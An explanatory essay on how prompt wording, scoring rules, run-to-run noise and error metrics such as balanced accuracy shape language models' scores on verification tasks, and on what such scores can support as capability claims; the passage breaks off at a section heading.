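# What a Single Prompt Measures: Prompt Wording and Capability Claims in Language Model Verification Tasks

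## Verification tasks and the parts of a verification prompt

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that continues the text it is given. The text a person supplies is the prompt. People use these models to write text and software, and also to check what other people or models have written. In a *structured verification task*, a model checks a given object against stated criteria and returns a verdict from a fixed set, often just "pass" or "fail". Asking a model to improve an essay is not a verification task. Neither is asking which of two essays is better, because the model then compares the essays with each other instead of checking each against a criterion.

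In some verification tasks, a model checks a claim against a record. For example, someone might claim that no paper at a 2024 conference had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model gets a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase, and has to say whether the list settles the claim or leaves it open. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made up of several thousand questions like this one.

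Another verification task is checking a program against a written requirement. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gathered more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a requirement in plain English, one correct program and one faulty one. In the simplest version of their test, the model read the requirement and one of the programs, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the code met the requirement, without running anything.

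The third example is checking a report against a checklist. Hundreds of medical journals endorse CONSORT, a list of what a clinical trial report should contain. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had models judge 150 published trial reports on 37 checklist items each, marking each item as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable.

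In all three cases, someone other than the model set the criteria beforehand. This is hard because software requirements can be ambiguous or contradictory. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial workflow in which one AI component extracts the rules that anyone could check and flags the rest, and another then examines the code. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that the source of the criteria limits what any verdict can guarantee, however good the checker is.

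### One prompt, taken apart

Suppose a company wants a model to check travel expenses. Somebody in the finance department writes this prompt:

> Below are a travel expense claim and the file that goes with it. Does the claim comply with the travel policy? Pass the claim only if the file clearly shows that it complies. If a document is not in the file, assume that it does not exist. Answer these checks with yes or no: (1) Is there a receipt for every expense? (2) Did every hotel night cost 150 euros or less? (3) Did a manager approve the trip before it began? If any answer is no, the claim fails. You may reason for up to 200 words first. End with a line that reads VERDICT: PASS or VERDICT: FAIL.

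The writer of this ordinary-looking prompt had to make seven choices, and whoever wrote the program that collects the verdicts made an eighth.

| Part | Choice made here | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the claim comply? | Does the claim break the policy? |
| Acceptance rule | Pass only if the file clearly shows compliance | Pass unless the file shows a breach |
| Missing information | A document not in the file does not exist | A document not in the file may exist elsewhere |
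| List of checks | Receipts, hotel price, prior approval | The same three, plus a business reason for every taxi |
| Aggregation rule | One "no" fails the claim | One "no" is tolerable, two are not |
| Room for reasoning | Up to 200 words | None, verdict only |
| Answer format | A last line with one of two verdicts | A form with a field for every check |
| Reading program | Takes the line that starts with VERDICT | Takes the first "pass" or "fail" in the answer |

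The acceptance rule and the aggregation rule are easy to confuse. The acceptance rule sets what the file must show for the model to pass a claim, and therefore how much doubt is enough to fail it. The aggregation rule combines the answers to separate checks into one verdict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models grade security reports using the same aggregation rule as the finance department, "every check must pass".

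A prompt can state an acceptance rule in what looks like a passing remark. The longest of Jin and Chen's prompts contains the sentence "Please ignore any indentation error and lack of type hinting!" (Type hints are optional notes in a program about what kind of data it handles.) If another team copied the prompt without this sentence, the model might reject programs that Jin and Chen wanted it to accept.

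Missing information deserves its own line in the prompt because it can change the correct answer even when every visible fact stays the same. In Min and colleagues' example of conference titles, the absence of the phrase proves that no such paper exists if the list is the official index of the whole conference. It proves nothing if the titles are the top twenty results of a keyword search, or if they are a complete index of the main track but the question covers all tracks. The finance department chose a closed-world rule, which counts missing facts as false; an open-world rule would count them as unknown. Under CONSORT, an article fails certain items if it doesn't mention them. He and colleagues found that the models' most frequent systematic error was to treat these items as "not applicable". For example, when an article did not mention any change to the trial's methods, the models concluded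 that the item did not apply.

The room a model has for reasoning also depends on a setting outside the prompt. The software that runs the model cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under different limits. It scored 0.08% with 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, which could be mistaken for mediocre mathematical ability, but the limit had cut off 59.2% of the answers. This result comes from one model on arithmetic, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for expense claims. But a verifier that reasons first and gives its verdict on the last line can also lose the verdict if the limit cuts off its answer.

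Then a program has to find the verdict in the text. Verma ran three such programs on one fixed set of answers from the same model. The program that took the last number in each answer gave a score of 90.37%, and one that looked for the number after an agreed marker gave 87.87%. The loosest, which searched for phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. With the expense prompt, if an answer begins "This looks like a pass, but one hotel night cost 180 euros" and ends with "VERDICT: FAIL", a program that takes the first "pass" or "fail" it finds will record a pass.

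Some answers contain no verdict that the program can find. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to say in free text which of two answers was better, and the program could not read about 24% of the replies. Ayyagari then switched to a setting that forces the model to fill in a fixed field. Evaluators disagree about how to score unreadable answers. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs that models write, keeps them in the total and gives them no credit, while *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) leaves them out. The two methods give very different scores when many answers are unreadable. Suppose a model checks 100 claims, the program can read 76 of the verdicts, and 68 of those are right. The score is 68% by the first method and 89% by the second.

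The scoring of unreadable answers can also make a model seem more accurate when its answers have not improved. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, counts unreadable answers as wrong. Several models seemed to gain accuracy under compression, partly because the program that read their answers read short answers more reliably. For one small model, the share of readable answers rose by 38.7 percentage points from 49.2%.

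The prompt is therefore only part of the test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the whole test, which covers how evaluators select items, format prompts, query the model and score its outputs. It recommends that evaluators record the prompt templates and scoring configuration along with the results.

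### Two errors and two kinds of accuracy

A verifier can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is passing an object that does not meet the criteria, and *false rejection* is failing an object that does. Suppose the finance department tries its prompt on 100 old claims whose correct verdicts it knows.

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that comply | 12 | 8 | 20 |
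| Claims that break the policy | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad claims that the model passes, 4/80 = 5%. The false rejection rate is the share of good claims that it fails, 8/20 = 40%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{12+76}{100} = 88\%.$$

*Balanced accuracy* takes the share of right verdicts among the good claims, the same share among the bad ones, and averages the two:

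$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{12}{20}+\frac{76}{80}\right) = \frac{60\%+95\%}{2} = 77.5\%.$$

An accuracy of 88% is only 8 points higher than the 80% that would come from answering FAIL to every one of these claims. Always answering FAIL would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. Accuracy also depends on the mix of good and bad claims. If 80 of the 100 claims had been good and 20 bad, the model, with the same two error rates, would have got 48 + 19 = 67 right. Its accuracy would have fallen by 21 points, but its balanced accuracy would still be 77.5%.

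This happens with real tests. Asgari and colleagues had a model write a checklist for grading security reports. When another model used the checklist, it passed only 5.6% of the correct reports and caught 98.6% of the flawed ones, so it failed nearly everything. Those rates give an accuracy of 89% on a set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, and 52% on an evenly divided set. In the CONSORT study the imbalance ran the other way, with 69.7% of the items compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 80.6% accuracy there, about eleven points more than it would have scored by labeling every item compliant. None of the sixteen models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, was any good at finding the non-compliant items.

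The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which violated a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and Judge B caught 57%, but B raised fewer false alarms. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, while A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges, and they are right when scores are compared across test sets with different proportions of violations. However, balanced accuracy treats the two types of error as equally bad. A verifier with 5% false acceptance and 40% false rejection scores 77.5%, and so does one with those rates swapped, although a bank would not consider the two interchangeable. Both error rates should therefore be reported alongside any single figure.

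Papers also differ in which case they call "positive". Jin and Chen treat a correct program as the positive case, so a false negative is a correct program that the model rejected. Collot and colleagues treat a violation as the positive case, so a false negative is a violation that the model missed, which is a false acceptance. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" each keep the same meaning whichever case is called positive.

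### The same prompt, run twice

The finance department runs its prompt again the next morning on the same 100 claims, and some of the verdicts differ even though nobody has changed anything.

Answers to the same prompt vary partly by design. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software normally picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Runs can still differ at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that processors add up numbers in an order that depends on how many other requests they are handling, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The rest of the answer can then change too. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran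 one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. With software that removes the dependence on other requests, all 1,000 were the same. Commercial services do not guarantee identical answers, and some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero.

The wording of an answer can change while the verdict stays the same, so changed verdicts need to be counted separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one small OpenAI model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. Ayyagari ran four models ten times each at temperature zero and found rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, so one model's rate does little to predict another's.

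Most of this evidence comes from models that pick the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closer to verification because its models decided whether an answer met a single criterion. One of them, Luna, judged 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. Another, Jev, returns a probability that the criterion is met, and its verdict changed only in cases where that probability averaged between 0.4 and 0.6.

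An overall score can hide changes in individual outcomes. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, with win, tie and loss as the possible outcomes, and repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Allowing ties creates many close calls, so outcomes on a pass-or-fail task may well be more stable.

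The *noise floor* is how much results differ between runs when nothing in the set-up has changed. An evaluator finds it by running the same prompt several times on the same items, and NAAIMES recommends doing this routinely. Without it, an evaluator can't tell how much of a change in results is due to a new wording. If a second run of the expense prompt changes 6 verdicts out of 100, and a reworded prompt changes 9, then most of the 9 might have changed without the rewording. A low noise floor is not a sign of quality, though, because the rubber stamp always gives the same verdict and so has a noise floor of zero.

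Studies usually report how well a model verifies as a *fixed-prompt score*, the model's measured result on a set of items under one prompt, answer format and scoring rule. The expense prompt and its reading program involved eight choices. Even with only two options for each, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to set up the test, and a fixed-prompt score comes from one of them. Which of these choices does a published score depend on?

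## What a capability claim adds to a score

A published score can depend on all eight choices, as well as on the items that the evaluator picked. Written as a function, it is

$$S(m,p,I,r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r\big(m(p(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

The model $m$ includes its software settings, and $I$ is the set of $n$ test items. Each item $x_i$, for example an expense claim with its file, has a correct verdict $y_i$. The prompt $p$ turns the item into the text the model receives. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define prompting in the same way in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. The scoring rule $r$ gives an answer 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Balanced accuracy uses the formula twice, once for the good items and once for the bad.

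A change in the scoring rule alone can determine whether a model appears competent. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models each question on a hard test 100 times. The models beat random guessing when a majority of right answers was enough to pass a question, but mostly did not when all 100 answers had to be right.

A *diagnostic condition* is one setting of all four arguments, and its result describes what the model did in that setting, for example, "Model A reached 85% balanced accuracy on these claims with this prompt." "Model A can check expense claims" is a *capability claim*, because the speaker means it to hold beyond the prompt used in the test.

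### Four claims

The sentence "Model A can check expense claims" has at least four readings. To tell them apart, someone has to state a set $P$ of permitted prompts, $k$ of them, and a pass mark $t$. With the items and scoring rule held fixed, the readings are:

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| A succeeds under some prompt | $\max_{p\in P} S(A,p)\ge t$ |
| A succeeds on average over prompts | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in P} S(A,p)\ge t$ |
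| A succeeds under every prompt | $\min_{p\in P} S(A,p)\ge t$ |
| A is better than B under every prompt | $S(A,p)>S(B,p)$ for all $p\in P$ |

Suppose the finance department tries three prompts on two models. Model A's balanced accuracy is 85%, 70% and 55%, and Model B's is 75%, 72% and 69%. With a pass mark of 80%, only A passes under at least one prompt, but with a pass mark of 65%, only B passes under all three. B has the higher average, 72% to 70%, but neither model is better under every prompt. B's scores are also *prompt-invariant* if the department tolerates a six-point spread, while A's are not.

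A model that reaches the mark under every prompt also reaches it on average, and a model that reaches it on average does so under at least one prompt. Neither implication holds in reverse. A model can also beat another under every prompt and still be useless, because the other model may be even worse.

If the department had tried only the first prompt, it would have known that A clears 80% under at least one prompt, within sampling error. With only the third, it would have known that A fails to clear 65% under at least one prompt. Neither score alone would have settled anything about the average or about Model B.

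Some researchers use "capability" for something weaker still. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, measures it by the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem with many possible answers. But when there are only two possible verdicts, a verifier that flips a coin gets at least one right in five attempts 97% of the time, and there is no way to tell from the attempts which verdicts are right.

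### From the score to the claim

Getting from one score to a broader claim takes three premises:

1. The prompt asks for the task that the claim names.
2. The prompt represents the permitted prompts.
3. The prompt's effect on the score is small or, if the claim compares models, equal for all of them.

A prompt can fail to specify the intended task without producing a suspicious score. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) describes work for a competition in which models judge whether one algebraic equation implies another. The equations concern a set with a single operation, $\circ$, about which nothing else is known. If $x\circ y=z\circ w$ for all values, then all results are equal, so $x\circ y=y\circ x$. But $x\circ y=y\circ x$ does not imply $x\circ(y\circ z)=(x\circ y)\circ z$. If $\circ$ is the average of two numbers, their order makes no difference, but $0\circ(0\circ 4)=1$ and $(0\circ 0)\circ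 4=2$.

In one of Cázares's runs, the software failed to insert the equations into the prompt. The model had nothing to judge but still scored 56%. Cázares found the mistake and discarded the run, but the score alone would not have looked suspicious, since the same model scored 59.75% when it received the equations and no further help.

More often, the prompt asks for a slightly different task from the one being scored. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge proofs that human experts had already graded. One of their prompts asks the model to act as "a strict grader who pretends not to know much math". If the human graders accepted an obvious step without justification, a model will lose marks for following this instruction.

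The same study shows how badly a single prompt can represent the others. Naik and colleagues took three prompts from earlier work on proof grading, any of which could have been the only prompt in a respectable paper. In all three, the model's task is to judge whether a proof is correct. The strictest, which requires step-by-step checking, lowered the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3 points because the model rejected many correct proofs.

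Meincke and colleagues found that replacing "I order you to" with "please" changed results on single questions by up to 60 points, but the changes cancelled out over the whole test. When the average effect is small, the results are enough to support a claim about one model's overall score, but they may not be enough to rank two models that are a point apart.

The effect also varies across models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, a 2026 study of eye charts, compared answers under two prompts. Claude gave the same answer under both prompts for every chart, while Grok, in its fast mode, did so for only 42% of the charts. These results measure agreement, not accuracy, but a model that changes most of its answers can hardly be accurate under both prompts. Cázares saw a more drastic case of *model-by-prompt interaction*, where a change of prompt affects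 models differently. Given a long prompt full of rules for spotting false implications, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored 64%, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered "false" to every problem.

### What a model would do if it tried

Psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall and that poor control of their hands hides this knowledge.

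Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone therefore treats Nim's failure as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than the fact that they don't speak. An ill-suited prompt may be a similar obstacle for a language model, and a failure is better evidence that the model lacks an ability after evaluators have tried to remove that obstacle.

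Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do a task if there are some background conditions, including the prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and this requires no will or consciousness.

They add the part about trying because success under some prompt can be a coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has not added anything. In a subtler case from the algebra competition, according to Cázares, one entrant's prompt had the model count variables, measure how deeply the equations were nested and follow a decision tree, without doing any algebra. It scored 80% on one set of 200 hard problems. A later stage of the competition prevented this by giving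 no credit for a correct verdict without a machine-checked proof or a concrete counterexample, as *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, a 2026 account of one entry, explains.

Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the question changes in a relevant way and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a hotel price rises from 140 to 180 euros, a model checking expense claims should switch from pass to fail, but it should not switch if only the hotel's name changes. A model that rejects every claim fails this test because its output never changes.

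The test is insensitive when there are only two possible verdicts. A claim that breaks two rules still fails after someone fixes one violation, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the model noticed the fix. Evaluators need pairs of items in which one edit reverses the correct verdict.

A more serious worry is that if an evaluator may dismiss any failure by saying the model did not try, no result can count against the model. Harding and Sharadin answer that the evaluator must decide in advance what counts as trying and be wary when few attempts qualify. That helps, but a company whose verifier skips half of each file will not care whether it would have succeeded had it tried.

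Philosophers also raised a counterexample to such definitions long before language models existed. Someone might be so nervous that trying to dance only makes them flail, although they would dance well in other circumstances. Conversely, training might make a model incapable of ever attempting a task, even though "it would succeed if it tried" remained true. Harding and Sharadin concede the difficulty and amend their definition to require that there be something the model is actually likely to do that would lead to success. Firestone, too, acknowledges that the theoretical status of competence is disputed. The distinction can still guide experiments because it indicates which obstacles to remove before calling a failure an inability.

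In verification tasks, neither a single failure nor a high rate of caught faults proves whether a model can find errors. A model that fails under one prompt might have succeeded under another. Llama caught every false implication under the long prompt, but only because it answered "false" to all the true ones as well. Naik and colleagues' strict prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, and they did not treat this as proof that the models had found the errors.

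### Small models and olympiad proofs

Their study makes one of the best-supported claims of the "some prompt" kind. It compares two leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller models that anyone can download. The items are proofs that language models wrote for olympiad-level problems. In two of the three collections, a proof counts as correct only if human graders gave it full marks.

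Averaged over the three published prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading models did, but accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher. GPT-OSS-120B, the same model as in the algebra competition, sometimes repeated an invalid step and approved it. In another case, it filled in a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as complete.

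Naik and colleagues suspected that the model could find such errors but that general prompts did not get it to. They had an AI coding agent search for better prompts, using 200 proofs, 140 of them flawed. One of the resulting prompts exploits the model's tendency to repair proofs by asking it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs under at least one of a set of twelve prompts. An error counted as found only if the model's explanation matched a description of the error written by another model, though the researchers checked only 15 of those descriptions by hand.

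However, finding nearly every error with at least one of twelve prompts is a much weaker result than finding nearly every error with the same prompt. The strictest single prompt found 108 of the 140 errors. Someone who does not know where the error is cannot know which prompt to use. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts leads to a rejection would throw out many correct proofs, since single prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of the correct ones.

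A second search therefore optimised for balanced accuracy. It produced a procedure that calls the model twelve times, running one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. A proof passes if at least eight calls approve it. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the leading models. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, so Qwen's gain is good evidence that the procedure does more than exploit GPT-OSS-120B's quirks.

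But no single prompt closed the gap. When Naik and colleagues merged the prompts into one long prompt, it performed about as well as an ordinary prompt. Twelve runs of the best single prompt also fell short of the mixed procedure. Harding and Sharadin would treat an elaborate chain of calls as a new model. That seems too strict here, because counting votes takes no mathematical skill and the small model itself found every error that the procedure caught. The result supports the claim that GPT-OSS-120B can find most of these errors with suitable prompting, but not the claim that one well-written prompt is enough to get this performance.

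It also leaves open whether the small models are as good as the leading ones, because only the small models received the twelve-call procedure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested with the three published prompts, one of which worked very badly for GPT-5.2. Both might have scored higher with a search of their own. This matters for ranking the models' abilities, but not for a buyer who needs about 85% and wants a cheap model.

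### More than forty prompts and a ceiling

Cázares's search went less well. Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* that the competition aimed to see how much of a database of 22 million solved implications would fit into a short "cheat sheet" for a model. Cázares wrote more than 40 versions over five weeks. On a set of 400 hard problems, gpt-oss-120b without a cheat sheet judged 82.6% of the true implications correctly and 38.0% of the false ones. The best version raised these figures to 95.9% and 63.4%, for an overall accuracy of 79.25%.

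Other versions traded one kind of error for the other, and Cázares concluded that a single prompt meets a ceiling somewhere between 71% and 79%. This conclusion rests partly on a test with 50 problems, in which merging two prompts with opposite strengths gave roughly the average of their scores. But on all 400 problems, the merged prompt correctly judged 78.5% of true implications and 65.4% of false ones, almost exactly what one of the two original prompts had scored on the smaller sample.

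A finite search cannot prove that no better prompt exists, and Cázares calls the ceiling empirical. Another competitor's prompt reached 81.3% with the same model on the competition's official run of this problem set. That prompt, which its author had named "hard3_overfitted" after the set, scored 51.0% on a different set of hard problems.

Cázares's best prompt scored 79% in Cázares's own set-up, but with the same model it scored only 55.5% in the official run, slightly less than the 56.3% that the model got with no cheat sheet. Cázares attributes the drop to a different mix of problems and puts the official sample at 20, but 55.5% is not a possible score on 20 single answers. All the official scores that Cázares lists for this set fit a whole number of right answers out of 400, the size of the public set. The official run may well have used the same problems on another service with other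 settings, in which case the mix of problems cannot explain the drop.

### The price of picking the best prompt

The best score from a search is biased upward even when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose 40 prompts each have a true accuracy $a$, and an evaluator tests each on $n$ items. If the results were independent, the highest of the 40 scores would on average be about

$$a+2.16\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

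For a true accuracy of 70%, this gives 84% with 50 items and 75% with 400. The 14 extra points with 50 items are due to luck. In practice the bias is smaller, because prompts tested on the same items tend to do well or badly together. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another avoids the bias. Naik and colleagues came close to doing this when they ran their best candidates on 400 further proofs, but they then used those proofs to pick the winner.

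Besides luck, a search over prompts can pick up facts about the test items. In the algebra competition, the cheat sheet "98_hard200" scored 99.0% on a public set of 200 problems but 56.3% on the other hard set, the same score as with no cheat sheet. If $P$ contains every possible text, it contains the answer key, and the "some prompt" claim becomes true of any model that can look up an answer. The claim is interesting only if the prompt's author has not seen the items.

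Comparing models under one identical prompt at least prevents anyone from tuning harder for a favourite. Harding and Sharadin object that the same prompt may hinder one model and not another, so a fair comparison of abilities may need a different prompt for each. HELM, a large benchmark, used the same prompts across models, and its designers argued that prompting is part of user behaviour. Each position suits a different claim. A company that will use one prompt whatever model it buys should test with that prompt. Someone who wants to know which model is more able should tune prompts for each with the same number of candidate prompts, the same practice items and the same number of calls per verdict, and then test on fresh items.

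### What one prompt is good for

A fixed prompt lets us compare item types, but only for the model and prompt tested. Under two of Cázares's cheat sheets, gpt-oss-120b scored 92% on ordinary problems and far less on the hard ones. But which hard set was easier depended on the prompt. With one cheat sheet, the model scored 78.3% on the first hard set and 64.0% on the third. With the other, it scored 50.7% and 71.8%.

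The ranking of models can also change with the type of problem. In *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, Debtirtha Saha, another competitor, reports that under one cheat sheet gpt-oss-120b beat Google's Gemma 4 31B on ordinary problems by 77.8% to 52.0%, but lost on the hardest ones by 49.7% to 65.8%. Saha suggests that the larger model second-guesses the instructions. It may instead have answered "true" to nearly all of the hardest problems. Its accuracy and F1 score on them (F1 combines the share of "true" verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases found) are close to what a model would get by always answering "true" on a set split evenly between true and false.

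Fixed prompts also work well as regression tests, which check whether something has changed since the last version. If the finance department's supplier updates the model, running the old prompt on the old claims will show whether the verdicts have changed by more than the noise floor. Finding the cause of a change requires a separate check. Harding and Sharadin mention an apparent decline in GPT-4's programming between two versions, which occurred because the newer version formatted its code in a way the scoring rule could not handle.

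Repeated runs can narrow down what went wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents, gives the example of a model that attempts ten tasks four times each. It might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it might solve nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. The overall pass rate can be 60% in both cases, but in the first the model no longer solves some tasks, while in the second it has become unreliable. When the model only has to choose between two verdicts, an occasional success may be a guess, so repeated runs are more informative if it must also name the fault.

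A handful of fixed prompts can expose gross failures, but they cannot rank two good models. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, a 2026 study of very small models, used six prompts, including "8 + 5" and a question about the capital of Peru, to see whether a model answered directly or drifted off topic.

The strongest use of a score is to estimate how the tested setup will perform in deployment. If the finance department intends to deploy exactly the prompt, model, settings and reading program that it tested, on claims like those in the test, then the 5% false acceptance and 40% false rejection rates are such estimates, and the department doesn't need a theory of the model's competence. Harding and Sharadin call the ability to perform a task under such conditions a deployment-specific ability. They allow that a model may have it through memorised answers, as long as it is never given an item it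 has not memorised.

School exams also have fixed wording, and people still hire accountants based on exam results. Inferring ability from an exam relies on the same three premises, but they are easier to believe about people. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person does one intellectually demanding thing, we can assume they can do many others, but that we cannot assume this of a machine. Exam candidates have also usually taken the same course and can ask what a question means. It would be very surprising if a slight rewording changed most of one pupil's answers and none of another's, as happened with the eye charts.

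Where the premises do fail for people, schools adjust the exam. A pupil who is good at mathematics but reads the exam's language poorly may get extra time or a dictionary, for the same reason that psychologists tested babies without asking them to use their hands. A longer exam would not help that pupil, because more questions reduce random error but not the effect of the language, which is the same in every question. Similarly, testing the model on 10,000 expense claims under one prompt would give the finance department a very precise estimate of how it does under that prompt only.

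## Rewording a prompt without changing the task

The finance department could instead keep its 100 old claims and reword the prompt. What it would learn depends on the kind of change. A change of *surface form* affects only layout or vocabulary. A change of *procedure* affects how the model should check a claim. A change of *specification* affects what counts as a correct verdict.

| Kind of change | Example from the expense prompt | Correct verdicts |
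|---|---|---|
| Surface form | "Does the claim comply with the travel policy?" becomes "Is the claim in line with the travel policy?" | Stay the same |
| Procedure | A new sentence: "List every hotel night and its price before you decide." | Stay the same |
| Specification | A missing document "does not exist" becomes "may exist elsewhere" | Change for some claims |

Meincke and colleagues changed the surface wording of a prompt when they replaced "I order you to" with "please". One of Naik and colleagues' instructions, to check a proof step by step, concerns procedure. Another, to grade like someone who knows little mathematics, changes the task specification.

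A change to a prompt can test whether a model is prompt-invariant only if it leaves every correct verdict the same. This rules out changes of specification, after which even a perfect verifier would give some new verdicts. Changes of procedure can be used, but different results are less worrying after them than after a change of synonyms, because it is reasonable for the procedure to affect accuracy. For example, an accountant who lists every hotel night before deciding will catch more breaches than one who skims the file.

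### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

Let $y(p,x)$ be the correct verdict on item $x$ under prompt $p$. Two prompts $p$ and $q$ are *equivalent* on a set of items $I$ if

$$y(p,x)=y(q,x)\quad\text{for every } x\in I.$$

No model appears in this definition. Somebody has to work out the correct verdicts under both prompts without looking at a model's answers.

Suppose an editor tidies the expense prompt by changing "Did every hotel night cost 150 euros or less?" to "Did every hotel night cost under 150 euros?" The edit changes the correct verdict for a night that cost exactly 150 euros, even though it looks like a change in wording alone. If none of the 100 old claims includes such a night, the two prompts are equivalent on those claims, and any difference in verdicts comes from the model. The prompts may not be equivalent on next month's claims. Writing a few test items that fall exactly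 on the boundary of each criterion can help catch such slips.

Reading two prompts and judging whether they mean the same thing is quicker. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 5,044 paraphrases of task instructions, then checked them by hand and rejected 649, about one in eight. They still concluded that nobody needs to check such paraphrases. That may be right for an average over hundreds of paraphrases, but the lowest score could easily come from one that changes the task.

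Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, largely avoided the problem by changing only the prompt's formatting. They used fixed rules to vary capitalization, spacing, the punctuation between fields and the numbering of answer options.

### Two studies of older models

Both of these studies are dated, since they tested models from 2023 or earlier. For each of 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues drew ten prompt layouts at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because ten equally good layouts with a true accuracy of 70% would show a gap of about 4.5 points if each were tested on a different 1,000 items. But chance cannot explain the largest gap, which was 76 points for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

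The layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a second layout 14% of the time.

Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of prompts for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. They compared the resulting model rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones.

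They also report that on 15 of these 25 tasks, some pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 175 paraphrases form more than 15,000 pairs, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items.

The rankings agreed better on the hard tasks, where every prompt included an example of the answer format, than on the simple tasks. Some models may have been losing marks on the simple tasks for the form of their answers. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the tasks and the selection of models differed too.

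### How much of it was the scoring?

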